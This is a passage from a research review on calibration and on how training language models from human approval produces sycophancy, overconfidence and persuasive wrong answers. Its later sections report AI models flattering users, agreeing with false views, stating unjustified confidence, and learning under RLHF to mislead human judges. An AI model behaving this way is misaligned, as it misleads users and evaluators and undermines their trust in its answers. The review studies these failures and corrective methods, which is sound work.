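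This is weaker evidence for outcome feedback than it looks, because there was no group without feedback and the prices were in the news anyway. The price-only group's improvement could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.097), while the calibration feedback group's was very unlikely to be (p = 0.0003). The market also changed from week to week. The price-only group's calibration score went from 0.061 to 0.035 (lower is better), but someone who gave all six ranges equal probability every week would have gone from 0.079 to 0.057 without learning anything. Önkal and Muradoğlu acknowledge that market swings may explain part of the pattern.

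Their measure is also less demanding than the usual one. It compares the average probability given to each price range with the share of stocks that ended up there, so a student could get a perfect score by giving every stock the same forecast, provided it matched the market as a whole. Only the calibration feedback group improved in overall accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score for several outcomes. Its score fell from 0.887 to 0.818. Giving every price range an equal probability would have scored 0.833, so these students began worse than that and finished slightly better.

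In an experiment with a control group, outcome feedback reduced overconfidence. People saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries, forecast the next year's figure and estimated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the truth. Half of them learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, while the control group did not. Nobody received feedback on the last ten forecasts, during which the control group became more overconfident and the other group did not. Feedback also almost halved the tendency to forecast inflation too high, but it made the forecasts more scattered, so they were no closer to the truth on average.

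In a larger follow-up, learning the results twice helped as much as learning them ten times. This suggests that people learned one thing, that they were less accurate than they had thought, and lowered their confidence in all their forecasts. They were not much better at telling which countries were hard to forecast. Even with feedback, their average Brier score was about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

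*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the idea that calibration feedback works. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people chose which of two urban areas had more people and stated their confidence. One group learned whether each choice was right and saw their percentage correct after each block of questions. A second group also got a score that took their confidence into account and a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group.

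These samples are far larger than the 54 students in Stone and Opel's comparison of calibration feedback with no feedback, so the null result deserves a lot of weight, but it does not show that calibration feedback never works. Martin and Mandel wanted training that would scale, and they point out that successful methods have usually involved intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff talked each person through their results, and Stone and Opel asked students to repeat the advice back, which made the feedback harder to ignore than a score on a screen.

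Two other experiments fit this reading. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them see the predictions of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. People rarely looked at the equation's predictions, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback helped, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced overconfidence and led people to use the equation more. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested under 30 minutes of training on business students forecasting football games. Only the more challenging version of the training reduced overconfidence, and the reduction was modest. They call the study exploratory.

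Calibration feedback therefore seems able to correct people's general level of confidence if they take it in, but many don't. This limitation may not apply to language models, because a training algorithm adjusts the model in response to every score, while a bored participant can ignore feedback. The finding that people learn different things from information about outcomes and information about confidence carries over better to models.

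### Forecasting tournaments

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but from 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored forecasting tournaments. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. They could update their forecasts as news came in, and the organisers graded them with the Brier score once the result was known. Volunteers had almost no way to influence the events and nothing to gain by exaggerating, so the feedback was highly resistant to manipulation.

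Over the first three years, the forecasters' average confidence was only about 3 percentage points higher than their accuracy. As a question's deadline approached and more information arrived, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Overconfidence was worst among the most confident forecasts. Overall overconfidence was only about 1 point among people who were trained and worked in teams.

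In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Over four years of tournaments, it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with those of untrained forecasters. Practice also improved scores, largely independently of the training. A better Brier score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination improved, but trained forecasters were also less overconfident, which suggests that some of the gain came from better calibration.

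These results look much better than those of the political experts in Tetlock's earlier study. The tournament questions were precise and mostly resolved within months, so forecasters probably had more reliable cues than they would for long-term political change. The forecasters were also volunteers who enjoyed the task. Everyone received outcomes and scores, so the tournaments can't show how well calibrated the same people would have been without that feedback. But they do show that people can be well calibrated on messy political questions when the score rewards it.

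### Answering to an audience

In all this research, the right answer didn't depend on what anyone wanted to hear. Philip Tetlock had earlier studied accountability, the psychologists' term for expecting to justify your views to someone. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), he asked students for their opinions on controversial social issues. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to explain them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

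Students who knew the other person's politics moved their stated opinions toward that person's views. Students who didn't know considered more sides of an issue and how those sides related to one another. Both groups had to justify themselves, but a student who knows the listener is a liberal can do that by sounding liberal, while a student who knows nothing about the listener has to prepare for objections from any direction.

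Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, confirmed both effects and found that they depend on timing. When people had committed to a position before thinking it through, accountability led them to spend most of their effort defending it. An audience with unknown views encourages self-criticism only while people are still making up their minds.

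Accountability can also improve calibration. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants some of a stranger's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the rest. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who didn't have to, or who found out only after reading the answers. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The audience didn't favour any prediction that participants could have adopted to please it.

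Thinking in more complex ways doesn't always improve judgment. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from a mix of useful and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts weakened the influence of the useful ones, especially among people who expected to justify their predictions. Someone trying to anticipate every criticism may be reluctant to leave anything out.

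Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability produce careful, self-critical thought. Such thought is most likely when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and that the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgment. A rater with predictable tastes who scores only the final answer meets few of these conditions. Tetlock's students reported their opinions to someone, so the shifts don't prove that they changed their minds in private. This matters less for sycophancy, which is defined by what a person or a model says.

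### When people want to be right

People conform less when they care more about accuracy than about getting along. Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996), in *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along*, had people read short scenarios that brought one of these goals to mind, then prepare to discuss a political question with a partner whose opinion they knew. People with the goal of getting along shifted toward the partner's opinion, but it made little difference to those with the goal of accuracy. Quinn and Schlenker (2002), in *Can Accountability Produce Independence?*, found that people who had to justify a decision to an audience with known views could still resist those views if their goal was to be accurate.

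Whether feedback calibrates people or makes them conform depends on how well they can judge for themselves. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, showed people a picture of a suspect, then asked them to pick the suspect out of a line-up after others in the room, who were working for the experimenters, had given wrong answers. Some participants believed the task was a trivial pilot study. Others believed it would help the police, and they could win money for accuracy. Raising the stakes cut conformity from 33% to 16% when the pictures were easy to see, but increased it from 35% to 51% when they flashed by too quickly to see well.

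The second result may reflect good judgment. Someone who barely saw the suspect has good reason to think that the others saw more, and wanting to be right is a reason to listen to them. Some tests of sycophancy try to make the same distinction by separating a model's response to evidence from its deference to the user. If the finding about people applies to models, rewarding accuracy should reduce deference mainly on questions the model can answer well without the user's help.

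Wanting to be accurate does much less for calibration. Plous describes experiments in which people gave odds that their answers to factual questions were right, then could bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Answers with those odds should be wrong at most about 2% of the time. In the version where the experimenters played out the bets, 13 of 19 people accepted, but 12% of those answers were wrong, and all 13 people would have lost money if the experimenters had collected it. Plous also cites work by Joan Sieber in which people were more overconfident when they had more incentive to do well.

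## How learning from approval produces sycophancy

Students in Tetlock's study moved their stated opinions toward those of a listener whose politics they knew. Users often state their views in their questions, which gives a language model the same kind of information. If the people who score its replies tend to favour agreement, training can make the model agree with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues trace this effect through each step of RLHF, from the labellers' comparisons to the final optimisation.

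In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. A reply can agree with the user or correctly tell them that it can't. What the reward model learns about agreement depends on how labellers choose between these two kinds of reply.

### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, can show the reward model whether agreement should score above correction. Comparing two agreeing replies shows only which one labellers like better. For each mixed pair, let P be the chance that labellers prefer the agreeing reply. Its log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are zero when P is 50% and positive when labellers favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues define the labellers' bias, B, as the average of these log-odds over the replies the model would give before this stage of training.

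In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards. If that model describes the labellers correctly and there is enough data, it follows that

average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies = B

The reward model therefore scores agreement higher on average exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even when labellers choose agreement most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher average reward. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers' choices badly, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues prove, however, that the gap is still positive when B is large compared with the fitting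 error.

### How optimisation amplifies the gap

Recall that RLHF ideally multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), with r the reward and β the strength of the training. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false view and 0 for one that corrects it. The main theorem states that, on any one prompt,

change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the original model's replies, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those replies. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than correcting ones. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative.

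Because A is either 1 or 0, the formula also has a more concrete form:

change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original agreement rate, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average among correcting replies. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies). Light training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeing replies have the higher average reward (the mean-gap condition).

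Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time that muscle turns into fat, and agreeing always earns one unit more reward than correcting the claim. The odds of agreeing start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^β. If β is 1, the odds become 0.68, a 40% chance of agreeing.

| Original agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
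| 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Light training barely changes a model that almost never agrees with the false view, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. The same biased reward increases agreement much more where the model was already unsure. Knowing the right answer protects a model only partly, though. With β at 3, even a model that initially agreed 1% of the time ends up agreeing about one time in six.

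The gap in average reward can predict the wrong direction of change when training pushes hard. In a modified version of the example, agreeing replies always earn 1, while correcting replies earn 0 except for the one in ten that is excellent and earns 2. Agreement still has the higher average reward, and with β at 1 the agreement rate rises from 20% to 29%. With β at 3 it falls to 11%, because e^(βr) now gives the few excellent corrections most of the weight. Similarly, rare, very high-scoring flattery could raise the agreement rate on a prompt where correction has the higher average reward.

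These results apply to any trait that a reward model favours, including confident wording. They describe an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and the algorithm reaches the exact optimum, neither of which is true in practice.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the reward gap favours agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong view or an objection. For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 replies, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the replies.

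Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user had challenged an earlier answer than when the user had suggested an answer. Corrections therefore earned the higher reward on most prompts, so the reward models did not generally reward flattery. The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles, which could explain part of the gap. Companies often use much larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

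The next experiment used best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged but samples N replies and returns the one with the highest reward. A similar covariance formula applies, and increasing N acts much like increasing β. The researchers grouped the prompts by whether the reward gap favoured agreement or correction, then sampled replies without telling the model to do either. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction.

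This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies. But the gap came from replies that another model was instructed to write, and it still predicted what happened to ordinary replies. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than it was before that training. This can happen even if the gap favours correction on most prompts, because the size of each gap matters as well as its direction.

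### Earlier evidence

Before this theory, Ajeya Cotra argued in a 2021 blog post that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. Perez and colleagues (2022) then demonstrated sycophancy in models trained with RLHF in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. According to Sharma and colleagues, the study used multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy. Shapira and colleagues cite it as evidence that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

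Sharma and colleagues tested whether five assistants did this in ordinary tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often discussed it as that poet's work, although they could identify the real author when asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of labellers' choices collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, even with truthfulness and the other features held constant. But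 no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful replies.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgments. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the test compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against a truthful one. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing reply, because the correction gave no explanation and a similar reward model had picked the agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions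 got harder.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. This fits the later theory that one reward model can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so approval can't have been its only source.

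### Are labellers' preferences strong enough?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy. Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right, so the researchers had an AI grader judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

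| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. In hh-rlhf, the preference for agreement was much stronger where the user was right about a fact than where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The reverse was true in Chatbot Arena. The researchers conclude that human feedback doesn't generally favour flattery, but that particular mixtures of users, claims and instructions to labellers can. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and the model might then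 agree with invalid ones too.

A small preference for agreement can still have a large effect. If labellers choose the agreeing reply in 55% of mixed pairs, the reward gap is only 0.2. That gap raises an agreement rate of 20% to 23% when β is 1, and to 65% when β is 10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a model on them, so the gaps they found don't show how sycophantic such a model would be.

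One training experiment used an AI judge in place of people. The researchers chose 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write instructions for grading replies by each one. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. The instructions for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

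For each of 20 values, researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that rewarded the value and another copy with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and the second on 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. This is good causal evidence that a judge's preference for agreement carries over into the model it trains, and that more training amplifies it. The effect was small, though, even with values selected because they seemed likely to produce it. Values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

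### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

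The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. Choosing which model to release by how much users like it is a form of best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of replies. If the users who tried the update liked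 being flattered, OpenAI could not have detected the problem from their ratings.

This account is limited as evidence about cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The models received no training between the two conditions, so information about a user can increase sycophancy separately from the reward.

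### How people rate a model that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether people give flattering models better ratings. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or wrong. In two other experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

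Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering model 8 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced afterwards that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In written comments, people called the model objective or unbiased about equally often whether or not it flattered them, which suggests that many didn't notice the flattery and so couldn't mark it down.

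The experiments had no neutral condition. They compared the flattering model with one that treated the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned. Balanced advice might have scored better. Each person also rated only one model, whereas labellers in RLHF usually compare two replies side by side. The results still support the first step in the theory, because they show that people can give higher ratings to replies that worsen their judgment.

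The most widely quoted figure from Cheng and colleagues is that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done in 39% of the replies that explicitly took a side, while the models averaged about 87%, according to data in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The difference is 48 percentage points, but in relative terms the models endorsed the user about 123% more often. The Decoder correctly reported the gaps for individual models as 38 to 55 percentage points.

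The figure of 49 appears to be an average of three numbers. The first is the 48-point gap on advice. The second is 51%, the rate at which models sided with users of a Reddit forum whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate there is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The third is 47%, the rate at which models endorsed statements describing harmful or dishonest behaviour, for which the paper gives no human rate.

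The 48-point gap also depends on leaving out replies that didn't explicitly take a side, which were the majority for people and for every model. If those replies are counted, people explicitly endorsed the user in about 12% of replies to requests for advice, and the models in about 25% on average. The gap shrinks to 13 points, but the models still endorsed users about twice as often as people did, which is a safer summary than 49%.

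### Users who rate answers to their own questions

Labellers might favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may think an agreeing reply is kinder, even when they don't share the user's view. Or they may share the user's mistaken belief, so the agreeing reply looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions make feedback more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a separate labeller would share the user's misconception only some of the time.

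The researchers didn't test this, but it matters in practice because the thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. The Chatbot Arena results weakly support it. People there vote on replies to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims far more than the labellers in the other two datasets did. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, and hh-rlhf had a larger overall preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena. Using separate raters wouldn't remove the problem, because the raters in the misconceptions experiment had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves and still sometimes chose the reply that endorsed them.

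### Penalising agreement

If better labels are too hard to collect, developers can change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, whenever a reply agrees with a false view:

corrected reward = r − λA

They looked for the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt, measuring size by the KL divergence from the model that RLHF would otherwise produce. They proved that exactly one solution exists, with

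λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example, where agreement earned one extra unit, λ is also one unit and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty leaves the remaining 20% alone, since it only prevents an increase. It also leaves the ranking among agreeing replies unchanged, and likewise among correcting replies, so the model can still learn from everything else in the labellers' choices.

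Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false view. They haven't trained a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who made best-of-N selection less sycophantic by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. But nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would.

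Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. Before the Claude 2 reward model scored a reply, they added a short exchange to the conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-N selection then produced more truthful replies than it did with the unmodified reward model. They also tested a perfect scorer, which always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones, on replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply selected from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with the perfect scorer, which failed only when none of the replies was truthful.

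The agreement penalty requires knowledge of which users' views are false and a program that detects agreement, neither of which approval supplies. Without that knowledge, developers will also penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right. They can get it for questions with known answers, but not for most personal advice. The program that detects agreement becomes part of the training signal. If it misses replies that endorse a user's view only through what they emphasise and leave out, training will favour those replies over open agreement, and measured sycophancy will fall while users still hear what they wanted to hear.

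## How approval rewards confidence and persuasion

Many questions don't express a view for the model to agree with, but approval can still be a misleading training signal if the labeller can't check the answer. The labeller then has to judge by appearance, so training rewards whatever makes an answer look right, such as a firm tone or an impressive statistic.

Whether a confident tone raises a model's reward depends on how many mistakes the labeller catches. As an invented example, suppose that sounding confident adds 0.3 to the reward for any answer, and that the labeller subtracts 2 for each confident mistake they catch. If the labeller catches every mistake, sounding confident raises the average reward only when the chance of being wrong is below 15%, so hedging is better rewarded on harder questions. If the labeller catches one mistake in ten, even an answer that is certainly wrong loses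 only 0.2 on average, so the model gets the most reward by always sounding confident.

### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known measurement of this kind dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* tested GPT-4 before and after post-training, meaning all the training that follows next-word prediction. Using part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, or from under one percentage point to about seven.

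These are token probabilities, not confidence the model stated to a user. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, even though its calibration got worse. Because OpenAI combined human preferences with other rewards, including automated safety classifiers, the comparison can't show how much of the change came from approval.

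Later work on open models better separates the effects of each training stage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on written examples, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. The paper attributes the difference to the proper scoring rule used in the first two stages. If a sentence in the training text continues a certain way 70% of the time, the model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. Preference training has no comparable rule to keep the probability at 70%.

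Other evidence suggests that preference training may cause only part of the damage. *BaseCal* (2026) cites studies in which training on written examples also made models overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version was more sensitive to how a question was worded.

Preference training can raise token confidence even if labellers don't care about tone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one proposed mechanism, preference collapse, in which training shifts probability to one answer from others that may be correct. The formula for ideal RLHF shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, matching how often each is right, and the first earns one more unit of reward. If β, the strength of the training, is 2,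 the odds of the first answer are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 60% to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

The chat format may also raise a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. A difference in confidence between a base model and a chat model may therefore come from the format rather than from human preferences.

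### How people respond to confident wording

People seem to reward an assertive tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated replies that varied in assertiveness and asked human annotators to judge them. Annotators preferred the more assertive replies, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which replies contained errors. This distortion matters more for training than the preference does, because asking annotators to concentrate on errors wouldn't fully remove the bias. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

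*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) measured how often people would rely on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "It is likely it's", 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and zero for many other hedged phrases. Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

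People are right to rely less on a hesitant answer, and honest hedging is useful because they do. But if developers use people's reliance or satisfaction as the reward, a model that hedges only on questions it is likely to get wrong loses reward for hedging, unless raters can tell that the hedge was justified.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for the same bias. They took pairs of replies from a public test set that marks one reply in each pair as better, and added confidence scores on a scale of 0 to 10. When two copies of a reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3). This held for both the better and the worse replies. Preference datasets rarely include numerical confidence, so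 the reward models probably didn't learn this directly from labellers, but they may have generalised from a preference for confident wording.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways and asked each version to state its confidence. The table gives each version's ECE when it answered without writing out its reasoning. For the last two columns, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer.

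| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence scores | The same, with a corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
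| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

The paper reports that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but this model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests. Accuracy also rose on those four, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. For a second model, Mistral-7B, ECE changed by less than 0.02 on every test.

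The damage is clearer when the reward model also scored the stated confidence. ECE was higher after RLHF than before it on five of the six tests. On the mathematics and counting tests, ECE and accuracy add up to 1, which implies that the model stated full confidence in almost every answer. It was right about 10% of the time in mathematics and 50% in counting.

For the last column, the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies labellers had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. Only the reward model differs between the last two columns, so the comparison is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused much of the overconfidence. But the correction relies on labellers' choices rather than on whether the replies were true, so if labellers chose a persuasive falsehood, the corrected reward model would learn to favour stating it confidently.

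Another correction by Leng and colleagues leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average reward)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 1. High confidence increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one. Training with this adjustment gave the lowest ECE of any method on five of the six tests. However, the adjustment is linear in s, so if an answer's expected reward is even slightly above average, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 100%. This means the adjustment isn't a proper scoring rule, and the low ECE probably depends on training stopping well short of that optimum.

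### Are stated confidences better than token probabilities?

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested RLHF-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error.

This is good evidence that GPT-4's damaged token probabilities don't prove it couldn't give a useful confidence estimate. It doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence, because the comparison was between two measures of the same trained models. Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after RLHF, and found that scores clustered near the top of the scale afterward. The two results can both be true if preference training damages both kinds of confidence but affects token probabilities more. Leng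 and colleagues also used much smaller and far less capable models.

### Wrong answers that people accept

If approval favours answers that merely look right, training on it should make a model's mistakes harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For a reading task, they recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each reader had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a model's argument for one of the answers. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

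During training, the reward came from substitutes for the readers' and programmers' judgments. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on earlier judgments that people had made of similar arguments without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

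| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts by people | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people were wrong more often after RLHF than if they had guessed at random. They were still trying, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, 71 to 90% of judges made more mistakes after RLHF.

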